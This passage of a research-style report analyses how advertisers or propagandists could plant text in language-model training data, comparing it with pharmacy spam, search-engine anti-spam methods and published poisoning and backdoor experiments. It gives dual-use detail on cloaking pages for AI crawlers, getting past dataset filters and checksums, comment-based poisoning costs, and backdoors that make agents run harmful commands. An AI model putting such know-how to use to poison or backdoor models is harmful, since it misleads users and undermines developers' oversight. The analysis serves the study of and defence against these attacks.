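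Brand owners and card networks soon began targeting the bank accounts that receive suspect stores' payments. An investigator for a brand buys something from a store, and the card network identifies the bank that received the money. The network then tells that bank to deal with the account or face a fine. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) obtained details of about 170 such complaints. They also attempted 676 purchases from 25 pharmacy and 15 counterfeit-software programmes over two years. With few exceptions, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

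Sellers also stop using accounts for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened after an account went out of use with and without a complaint:

| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

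Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. The evidence that complaints put sellers out of business is weaker, since the two columns barely differ in the last row. The difference was larger for software, 38% versus 18%, but the 38% is based on only 16 accounts.

The sellers' messages are stronger evidence. One software company had complained about every counterfeit-software programme and then about each new account the programmes opened. In late November 2011 the operators of one programme told affiliates that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's name for counterfeit software), and a week later wrote that all the programmes had closed. Two had in fact survived by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no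 grounds to complain.

In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts that RX-Promotion used for controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. RX-Promotion could not take card payments for these drugs again until August. Its financial records show that they had brought in 48% of revenue while it could process payments for them. The programme also had to pay large fines, and lost money in at least one month.

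### Why bank accounts were the weak point

Hacked sites and domains were plentiful, but few banks would accept this business. GlavMed and SpamIt used 21 payment companies over the years, and three of them handled 84% of revenue. Every affiliate's sales depended on these few accounts, no matter how many websites they controlled. An investigator could identify an account by making a purchase of a few tens of dollars.

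Losing an account was also expensive. Finding a new bank could take weeks, and the old one might keep money it held. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. RX-Promotion took in about $1.1 million a month, so a bank could be holding up to $670,000 of its money at any time. By comparison, RX-Promotion spent $114,000 on domains in seven months.

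Sellers found ways around the complaints, but these workarounds tended to lose customers or increase the sellers' risks. Some pharmacies asked new customers for photo identification to keep investigators out, and one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders then went through. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions whose names customers might not recognise. In the last two months of the study, sellers disguised the nature of the business in nearly 70% of pharmacy transactions, for example by classing them as groceries. Disguising transactions in this way could bring heavy penalties. Software sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin had little success.

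These interventions did not end the trade. A decade later, Fittler, Paczolai and colleagues (2022) still described search redirection as one of the techniques illegal online pharmacies used most often. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) examined a newer method that does not require spammers to keep sites hacked, and identified more than 11 million distinct advertising texts for drugs and other illicit goods.

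### What a manipulator of training data would lack

Search spammers could quickly learn what worked. According to *Search + Seizure*, a new domain could be ready to attract search traffic in 24 hours. The Chanel store's statistics showed which doorways had sent it customers, and the pharmacy programmes recorded which affiliate had brought in each sale. An affiliate could therefore move money from a failing method to a better one within days.

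Somebody planting text in training data would have neither quick results nor sales records of this kind. Suppose the mattress maker hires ten affiliates to publish praise for its mattress where training crawlers will find it. If a customer later says that a chatbot recommended the mattress, the company can't trace that sale to any of the ten. It therefore can't pay commission on sales and has to pay for pages instead, including those that achieve nothing.

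A new page or domain costs the mattress maker as little as it cost a pharmacy, and losing a page matters less once a crawler has copied it. But if a filter removes a page, the mattress maker has to wait for a later model before a replacement can have an effect, whereas the Abercrombie seller was back in business within a day.

The mattress maker, however, would be much less exposed to complaints to banks, the measure that hurt the pharmacies most. It sells a lawful product, so an ordinary bank will process its card payments, perhaps for less than 2% of revenue instead of the 10% or more that risky sellers paid. It is also praising its own mattress, so no other brand has a counterfeit to complain about. A government spreading propaganda has no customers to charge. Complaints to banks would still work against an illegal pharmacy that planted text in training data, because it would need a bank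 to process payments for its pills.

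## How search engines demoted spam, and which methods carry over to training data

Search engines fought spam mainly by lowering its rankings. They judged a page by the links pointing to it, its text and the site it came from, and their staff penalised some sites by hand. Builders of training datasets can copy some of these methods, but others depend on things only a search engine has.

### Trust passed along links

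PageRank, Google's original ranking formula, scores a page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Every page also gets a small fixed score, even if nobody links to it. Spammers exploited this by building link farms, large groups of pages that exist only to link to another page. With the usual settings, 1,000 farm pages that link only to the mattress maker's page would add 850 times that fixed score to it.

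Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving the fixed score only to a small set of sites that a person had checked. They assumed that good pages seldom link to spam. The trust score of a page p is

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to. The checked pages share the fixed score d equally, and every other page has d = 0. The factor α, usually 0.85, reduces the trust passed along each link.

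Suppose a consumer magazine is the only checked page. It links to a sleep blog and to the mattress maker, and the blog links only to the mattress maker:

| Page | Calculation | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 0.15 × 1 | 0.150 |
| Blog | 0.85 × 0.150/2 | 0.064 |
| Mattress maker | 0.85 × (0.150/2 + 0.064/1) | 0.118 |

A farm of 1,000 pages would now add nothing to the mattress maker's score, because no trusted page links to the farm, so its pages have no trust to pass on. The mattress maker would have to get links from trusted pages. Spammers did this by posting links on message boards, or by putting something useful, such as copies of software documentation, on a site with hidden spam so that other sites would link to it.

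Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine, starting from 178 checked sites. They sorted the sites into 20 groups by score and inspected a sample. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, whereas almost 20% of the second-highest PageRank group was spam. Lower TrustRank scores were much less useful for separating good sites from spam. Keeping only the top ten groups would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86%, but would have removed 45% of the good ones. More than a third of all the sites had no links from other sites, so TrustRank could not separate good from bad among them.

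Search engines could also look for the farms themselves. Hundreds of sites that share one network address, or that all link to the same few pages, probably have the same owner. According to Ostendorff's *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), Castillo and colleagues showed in 2007 that link patterns identified spam better than page text alone.

### Judging text and whole sites

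A classifier trained on labelled pages can detect signs of spam such as long lists of city names or a phrase repeated unnaturally often. Google's rules give both as examples of keyword stuffing.

Google's Panda update of February 2011 applied this kind of judgement to whole sites. Google asked outside testers questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card, and built a classifier to reproduce their ratings. A site with many poor pages could lose rankings for its good pages too. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States.

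Google's Penguin update of April 2012 demoted sites that had bought or built links to themselves. At first, a site that removed its bad links could not recover its ranking until Google next ran Penguin, which could be more than a year later. Since 2016 Penguin has run continuously, and it mostly ignores bad links instead of demoting the whole site.

### Penalties imposed by hand

In February 2006 Google removed BMW's German website from its index. The site had given crawlers pages full of terms such as "Gebrauchtwagen" (used car), while a script redirected human visitors to a different page. BMW took the pages down, and Google restored the site within days.

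Five years later, *The New York Times* investigated why the department store J.C. Penney ranked first for searches as general as "dresses" and "bedding". The newspaper found links to the store on about 2,000 pages, many of which had nothing to do with clothes or furniture. Google then lowered the store's rankings by hand. The store fell from first place to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" in about two hours.

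Both companies wanted customers from Google and could regain their places in its results by removing the spam. A spammer with a disposable domain has less reason to do so.

### What the rules covered in late 2026

Google bans cloaking done "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". One of its examples is adding text to a page only when a search engine requests it. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

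Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The rule applies whether people or machines write the pages. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* describes widespread manual penalties for sites with excessive AI-generated content.

In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. However, the policies still concern Google Search. Google tells site owners to exclude mass-produced pages from Search, but an owner can do that and leave the same pages open to crawlers such as GPTBot and CCBot.

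Microsoft's rules for the search engine Bing address AI manipulation more explicitly. In July 2024 Microsoft banned prompt injections aimed at Bing's language models and threatened offending sites with demotion or removal (Search Engine Roundtable, *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, 2024). Search Engine Journal described a broader rewrite in February 2026, which extended the section on keyword stuffing to cover language engineered to trigger citations or AI responses. Microsoft accepts generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing content so that AI systems mention or recommend something, and advises sites to state facts directly and keep each page to one topic. The mattress maker can therefore write clearly for Bing's assistant, Copilot, but may not stuff its page with phrases designed to get it cited.

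Anthropic's usage policy now prohibits seeding search and AI answer sources with misleading content, according to *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (Southern, 2026). The rule applies to people who use Claude, so the mattress maker would break it by having Claude write fake reviews for AI systems to find, but probably not by writing the reviews itself and sending them to ClaudeBot.

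OpenAI has no comparable rule in its crawler documentation or in *Publishers and Developers*, its guide for website owners. The guide explains how to appear in ChatGPT's search results and opt out of training, but does not mention cloaking. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, appears to have published no such rule either.

The search consultant Mike King is therefore right about OpenAI's instructions to website owners when he writes that "ChatGPT does not have guidelines", but his claim doesn't hold for AI answers in Bing or Google. In *Quick Tip*, King (2026) mainly recommends hiding valuable material from AI crawlers so that competitors can't get a chatbot to copy it. He also calls adding text for those crawlers a viable tactic, though he warns against cloaking for Google. His sample code checks the user-agent string for Google-Extended, which never appears there, so the code would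 not affect the pages that Google collects for Gemini.

### How Common Crawl ranks domains

Common Crawl already uses links to decide how much of each site to fetch. It publishes a web graph, a map of which hosts and domains link to which others, and calculates each one's harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from domain y to domain x. A domain that links directly to the mattress maker adds 1 to its score, and a domain two links away adds ½. A domain with no chain of links to the mattress maker adds nothing.

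If the mattress maker has no inbound links and builds 1,000 farm domains that link to it, its harmonic centrality rises by 1,000. A single link from a news site to which a million other domains link would raise it by about 500,000. That increase stays the same even if the news site links to thousands of other companies, whereas TrustRank would divide the news site's trust among them. Harmonic centrality also doesn't start from a set of checked sites, so it measures how well connected a domain is rather than whether anyone should trust it.

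Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained in a 2020 online thread, *page level webgraph? and opening BVgraph files*, that domain ranks determine how many pages and subdomains the crawler, CCBot, may fetch from each domain. If a manipulator alters thousands of pages on an obscure domain, CCBot may therefore fetch only a few of them.

*How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool, built by a search consultant, for comparing domains' ranks. Common Crawl added its own domain lookup in March 2026, announced in *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade*. A manipulator can use either tool to check whether new links are raising a domain's rank, long before any model trains on its pages.

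Burns, who works for Common Crawl, reports the consultants' theory that a higher rank leads to more frequent crawling, which gives a page more weight in training data. The link between crawl frequency and weight is doubtful, because deduplication can remove repeated copies of a page. Common Crawl also says that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive, because its crawler obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

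The ranking also doesn't reliably lead the crawler to better text. Ostendorff, also at Common Crawl, simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages. When it chose hosts by harmonic centrality, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as when it chose at random, depending on which classifier judged quality. A crawler that knew each host's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

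### Applying the defences to a training set

A dataset builder could use trust scores to include fewer pages from doubtful domains. This would hurt a spammer who registers a thousand new domains, because trusted sites would have no reason to link to them. It would do little against an established mattress maker with genuine links from magazines, or against a hacked university site. Trust scores also wouldn't reveal a paragraph that a site serves only to GPTBot, because they are calculated from public links.

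OpenAI may already restrict retrieval to trusted sources. ChatGPT limits some searches to particular sites, and a writer in Search Engine Journal infers from this that OpenAI is trying to keep spam out of its answers. Restricting retrieval would not protect the model from spam in its training data.

A strict trust threshold based on link scores may also remove useful text from peripheral sites. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections of web pages and tested them on 23 tasks. Choosing pages by a measure closely related to PageRank brought no improvement. They also measured how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. An equal mix of central and peripheral hosts by this measure scored 41.4% on average, compared with 39.8% for a random selection. They did not test whether any selection resisted manipulation.

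Content classifiers carry over most directly, since curation pipelines already rely on them. But these classifiers predict whether text will help a model learn, and a fluent, informative article that overpraises a mattress may still do that. They also disagree with one another. Ostendorff compared how classifiers ranked hosts with how GneissWeb, a filter developed at IBM, ranked them. Two classifiers from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC project had correlations of 0.53 and 0.54 with GneissWeb, while the DCLM project's classifier had almost no correlation (−0.06). A page that one company rejects may therefore get into another company's training data.

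Judging whole sites, as Panda did, could work for ordinary quality. Ostendorff found that differences between hosts accounted for roughly half of the variation in page scores. The quality of three pages from a host correlated at 0.53 with the quality of its remaining pages. He proposes that a crawler sample about three pages from each host, then fetch more from the hosts that score well.

A cloaking site can choose what the crawler sees, so the pages sampled first may be a poor guide to the rest, even if an honest site's pages tend to resemble one another. The mattress maker could serve excellent articles to a crawler that samples this way until it begins fetching more of the site, then put its planted paragraph on a few of the later pages.

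For a dataset builder, the equivalent of a manual penalty is adding a site to a blocklist. If a newspaper exposes the mattress maker, Google can lower its site's ranking that day, as it did with J.C. Penney. An AI company can leave the site out of its next training set, but the model already in use keeps whatever it has learned from the site.

The blocklist also deters less than demotion in search results. Businesses that depend on search fear demotion, and the falling orders at some counterfeit-goods stores suggest they have good reason. Even *Time* magazine, which has served advertisements to AI agents, shows Googlebot the ordinary page. If the mattress maker's pages are excluded from a training set, the company loses only the influence it was trying to gain, and it may never find out. OpenAI could strengthen the deterrent by removing sites that cloak for GPTBot from ChatGPT's search results,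 which might reduce their traffic, but it has announced no such penalty.

Search engines can also learn from what people do after they see a result. Bing counts clicks and time spent on a page, according to *Bing Updates Webmaster Guidelines*, a summary by the marketing agency Tillison. A stored copy of a page doesn't include this data. Even if a dataset builder bought it, it would be misleading here, because visitors' satisfaction with the mattress maker's honest page would count in favour of a paragraph they had never read.

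### Discarding most of the web

A dataset builder does have one large advantage over a search engine, because it is freer to discard pages. Somebody who searches for the mattress maker by name expects to find its site, even if the site is badly written and has few links. Google also lets penalised sites appeal, and offers some of them mediation. Pretraining pipelines already discard most crawled pages, and a language model can work well without any particular page.

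This makes false alarms much less harmful. If one page in a thousand were cloaked, about three-quarters of Cloaker Catcher's alarms would be false. A search engine that removed every flagged page would wrong thousands of innocent sites, but a dataset builder would lose only 0.4% of its pages. The builder would still need a tool that can detect small additions, but it could be far less precise than one that a search engine uses to punish sites.

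Discarding every little-known site would do much more harm. Ostendorff estimated that one Common Crawl crawl had missed 58 million high-quality pages, many of them from regional news publishers and scholarly archives. Half were on hosts where the crawl had fetched less than a fifth of the known pages. A rule that favoured well-covered sites would also lose many of these pages, along with small blogs that had reviewed the mattress independently. The training data would then contain little about the mattress, and the model would depend on retrieval to answer questions about it.

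AI companies also have a weak incentive to filter out this kind of manipulation. Researchers usually choose filters by how well models trained on the filtered data perform on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, such as the 23 tasks that Badoni and colleagues used. A model could do just as well on those tests even if manipulated pages led it to recommend the wrong mattress.

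## Poisoning experiments: how little text changes a model

Planted text that gets past the filters still has to change what the model writes. Researchers study this through data poisoning experiments, in which they add their own text to a training set, train a model on it, and compare the result with a model trained on clean data. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. An advertiser instead wants the model to favour a brand whenever a customer asks. Backdoors need very little text, but there is much less evidence about how much text it takes to make a model favour a brand.

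### Altering content before it reaches a dataset

For years, papers on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do it, which it called split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them. By then, some of the domains have expired, and a new owner can put a different image at the old address, one that the dataset's maintainer never saw. In 2023, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or of a similar dataset called COYO-700M, would have cost about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that share is roughly 40,000 images,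 but far fewer can be enough. In a simulated attack, 1,000 altered images made an image-recognition model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Frontrunning poisoning works on datasets built from periodic snapshots, such as copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the revert preserves it permanently. Wikipedia's snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before the snapshot reached it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that bad edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and for a median of 8.2% across the other language editions they studied. They expected account bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures.

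The researchers also searched two image datasets for existing split-view poisoning attacks and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

### Why checksums do not stop cloaking

A simple defence against split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to publish a checksum for every image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. People who download the dataset then discard any image that doesn't match its checksum. Six of the datasets in the study adopted this defence.

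Checking images against their original checksums also discards a lot of good data, because sites resize and re-encode their images. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched.

The defence assumes that the maintainer fetched the content "prior to any attack", as Carlini and colleagues put it. A cloaking site can send altered content on the very first visit. Suppose a dataset with checksums lists the mattress maker's page:

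| What happens | Maintainer's copy | Later download | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new owner changes the page after collection | Honest | Altered | No match, so the altered page is out |
| The site cloaks against everyone who collects data | Altered | Altered | Match, so the altered page stays |
| The site cloaks only against the maintainer | Altered | Honest | No match, so the honest page is out |

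Everyone who trains on Common Crawl's archive gets the copy that CCBot received. A checksum can confirm that nobody has changed that copy since, but not that people saw the same page in their browsers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare against, and that users of web datasets rely on sites to send everybody the same content. They suggest, among other things, trusting information only if it appears on many different sites. This would hinder a mattress maker with a single site more than one with a hundred domains, and it would discard true facts that appear on only one page.

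Cloaking also removes the need for good timing. A Wikipedia vandal has to predict when the snapshot will reach an article, but the mattress maker can add the paragraph whenever CCBot requests the page.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier experiments usually measured poisoned text as a share of the training data. This suggested that larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

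The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used more training data for larger models, as is usual, so the largest models' training sets had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models'. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

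The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

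The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and whether this worked again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in its training. In another, the researchers poisoned the examples used to fine-tune a finished chatbot so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

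The 250-document result has important limits. Souly and colleagues did not post-train the models whose pretraining data they poisoned, so they do not know whether the backdoors would have survived in a finished assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. They also put the documents straight into the training set, without a crawler or filter, and a quality filter might well reject a page that is largely gibberish.

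### Why a brand is harder to plant than a backdoor

Suppose the same question appears repeatedly in the training data, followed n times by a planted answer and m times by a different one. If the model gives the planted answer probability p, its total prediction error (the loss that training tries to reduce) is

L(p) = −n log p − m log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = n/(n + m), so the model does best by reproducing the proportions in its training data.

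A trigger that appears nowhere else has no competing text, so m is zero and the best value of p is 1. Adding billions of documents without the trigger leaves m at zero. There only need to be enough poisoned documents for the model to learn the pattern, which took between 100 and 250 in the gibberish experiment. For a brand, m includes other people's writing in favour of its rivals, and m grows with the training set.

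The table applies the formula to 250 planted documents, using invented numbers of competing statements:

| What the user enters | Competing statements | Best p | Best p if the rest of the training data doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret trigger | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| "Is this little-known mattress good for back pain?" | 50 | 83% | 71% |
| "Which mattress is best for back pain?" | 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

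These percentages are only illustrative, because real models generalise from similar text instead of keeping a separate count for every question. They do show why obscurity helps the mattress maker less than it might hope. When a customer asks for the best mattress, the model's answer also draws on everything written about better-known brands. The 250-document result is therefore a very poor guide to how many pages it would take to win that recommendation.

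Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything also has to compete with the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grew. The damage rose roughly as a power of that share. They used larger poisoned shares than the backdoor experiments did because they were looking for general damage instead of one planted response.

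### What survives post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned pre-training data could give models backdoors and preferences that last through post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. In post-training, they turned each model into a chatbot using only unpoisoned data, first example conversations and then pairs of better and worse answers.

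| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the user's or operator's instructions, which may be private | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
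| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Answers shifted towards the planted choice |

The failure with harmful requests contrasts with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety training did not remove the backdoors. However, they had planted those backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the trigger still changed the answers to harmful requests, but often made them incoherent instead of useful to an attacker.

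The preference test is the most relevant to advertisers. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 pairs for factual comparisons. For each pair, they generated 50 questions, used 40 in the poisoned conversations and kept 10 for testing. The planted answers always favoured one randomly chosen product or the wrong fact. A test counted as a success if the model gave a higher probability to a sentence such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

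Poisoned models leaned towards the planted answers for both products and facts. One finished chatbot with 7 billion parameters wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California. Models of that size appear to be the largest in any published test of preferences planted in pretraining data. The result is good evidence that post-training does not always remove a planted preference, even when plenty of accurate text on the subject exists.

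But the dose was very large. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. If the 100 pairs shared it equally, each had about a million tokens, equivalent to 10,000 copies of a 100-token paragraph. This was probably far more than the rest of the training set contained on whether HP printers are better than Epson's, in which case n was much larger than m. With only 40 questions per pair, the same conversations must have appeared many times, and deduplication might have removed most of the repeats.

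Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poisoned text only for the attack that makes a model output gibberish. That attack still survived post-training when the poisoned text was 0.001% of the training data. Their study therefore doesn't establish the minimum amount needed to give a model a preference.

The test was also easier than winning a real sale. Each product question named both brands, and even a slight advantage in probability counted as a success. The mattress maker needs a chatbot to mention its brand without being asked about it and recommend it over many rivals.

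*Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of continued pretraining, examines whether repeated false claims can overwrite facts that a model has already learned. It suggests that next-token prediction may amplify a plausible false association, much as people become more likely to believe a claim they have heard before. If so, the simple formula would understate what a propagandist could achieve by repeating the same claim.

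### Backdoors in agents, and the effect of model size

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out commands on a computer. They planted a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. Their models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Post-training used only clean data and included reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for completing them.

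The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. At a dose of 0.1%, with a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's work, the success rate after post-training was 13.1% in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it was only 10.5% in the largest model.

These rates are much higher than the single-attempt rates. A rate of 10.5% over 32 attempts could mean the command appeared in as few as one attempt in 300. That is still a serious risk for an agent that works all day, but it would be of little use to an advertiser who needs a recommendation in a large share of conversations.

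The backdoor was much weaker when far less of the training data was poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training data, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the harmful command at least once for 1.4% of prompts. This figure comes from a single training run, and poisoning a larger share, 0.01%, gave only 0.8%, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Even this weak backdoor took ten times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor, which suggests that a small number of documents may not be enough for a complicated behaviour that also has to survive post-training.

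Hu and colleagues found that backdoors became more effective in larger models, whereas the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted lost more of their effect in larger models after post-training. One possible explanation is that clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently, but it contains many ordinary questions and balanced answers, which could weaken a preference. However, the two teams used different training data and measured different things, and neither tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters.

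Commercial models are far larger, and many also have a training stage between pretraining and post-training that emphasises high-quality text. Hu and colleagues do not know how that stage would affect planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers find out by putting harmless backdoors into large training runs at known doses and checking which survive.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models released with harmless backdoors for others to study. The developers included 25,600 poisoned examples for each of two triggers. One trigger switches the model's output from English to French, and the other from English to German. Researchers can use these models to test ways of finding and removing backdoors, but the large number of poisoned examples makes them less useful for learning how little text is enough to create one.

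### What advertisers and publishers could use

A secret trigger phrase does not help sell mattresses, because customers won't type it. They type phrases such as "best mattress for back pain", where poisoned text has to compete with text that already exists.

An invented term could be an exception. Suppose the mattress maker coins a name for its foam and writes almost everything published about it. A customer who sees the name in an advertisement and asks a chatbot about it may then get the company's own account, because the model has few other sources. The company would have created a data void, a question on which few reliable pages exist. None of these experiments tested this case, but it is the commercial case that most resembles a backdoor, and it does not require cloaking because the company can publish its claims openly.

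*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoning attack with a commercial goal. Poisoned training examples about organic chemistry led a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, to include the brand NordVPN in its answers. A model can therefore learn to advertise from examples on an unrelated subject. However, the poison was in material for training the model to reason, not in crawled web pages. AI companies usually choose such post-training data more carefully than pretraining data, so the mattress maker's website would be much less likely to get into it.

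Zhang and colleagues point out that publishers could use the gibberish backdoor to stop an assistant from producing anything useful after it retrieves their pages. A publisher would first have to plant the backdoor through training data, then put the trigger on its own pages.

Poisoning could also help a company find out whether a model has trained on its text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed a method they call indirect data poisoning and used it to teach models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training text. They added passages that changed the model's weights in much the same way as training on the secret would have, so someone searching the training set for the secret would not find it.

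To test a model, the dataset owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The models in the experiment had a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would be among those 20 about 0.04% of the time. Several matches are therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the poisoned data. The method worked on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned, and it did not noticeably reduce their scores on standard tests.

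For the mattress maker, such a test could show whether a model had been trained on its pages, but not whether they had changed any recommendations. The method also requires knowing the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens, which AI companies may not disclose. The lowest effective dose Bouaziz and colleagues found was 0.001% of the training data. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, far more text than a mattress company is likely to have on its website.

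## Brand claims planted in web comments and advertisements

People can put text on a popular website they don't own by posting a comment or buying advertising space. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to estimate how often such text would get into a training set. They found that a small fraction of comments would, but ordinary advertisements would not. They then trained models on planted brand claims. The claims clearly shifted the models' preferences at first, but most of the shift disappeared during instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations.

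### How often a comment reaches the training data

The researchers searched 100 of the files that make up Common Crawl's archive for December 2025. They found comment software on 372,883 pages, mostly WordPress, but only 84,429 of those pages (23%) let people post without an account. They then put a number on each of the three terms in their formula for the chance of inclusion:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

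An attacker could post on 3.4% of the sampled pages. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments when it turned those pages into plain text. Of the pages that still contained the comment, 5.5% passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates imply that a planted comment would get through both steps on about 0.13% of the sampled pages, or one in 740.

At that rate, getting 250 planted documents into the training data would take about 190,000 pages chosen at random. But an attacker has no reason to choose at random, since it is easy to see whether a page accepts comments. If every chosen page does, the first term becomes 1 and the number falls to

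250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 pages

The figure of 250 comes from backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, praise for a mattress competes with other text, so the mattress maker can learn very little from the 6,300 pages about how many comments it would need.

Graf and colleagues tested on their own copies of WordPress, with default settings, to avoid the risk of harming real websites or their users. They posted comments by three automated methods, all of which worked without logging in. Many real sites have spam filters or moderators. If these removed half of the comments before the crawler visited, the attacker would need 12,600 pages.

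### Whether the estimate holds for other datasets

The 5.5% looks realistic for Dolma 3, the dataset whose filters Graf and colleagues used. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models trained on that dataset, rule-based filters kept 15.4% of 252.6 billion documents. About a third of the web pages left after deduplication went into the final training mix. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.0%, which excludes the effect of deduplication. That step removed three-quarters of the documents that had passed the rule-based filters, partly because Dolma 3 combined 104 crawls and many contained the same pages.

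Deduplication limits what an attacker can post. Dolma 3's builders also looked for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more inside different documents and removed most of the copies, so a long comment pasted onto thousands of pages would largely disappear. A typical planted text in Graf and colleagues' study was about 300 characters long, short enough to escape this step.

Other pipelines could give very different results. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same web pages through three extraction programs and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, 61% passed with only one. Among these programs, Trafilatura is designed to capture comments, lists and tables, while jusText focuses on full English sentences.

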